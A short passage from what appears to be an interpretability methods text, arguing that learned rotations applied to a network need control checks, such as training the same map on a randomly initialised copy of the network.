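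Rotations need the same checks. In some of the experiments, a rotation reached a higher accuracy on the task than the network itself, which suggests that even a linear map can partly learn the task. Training the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights would show how much of the accuracy comes from the map.
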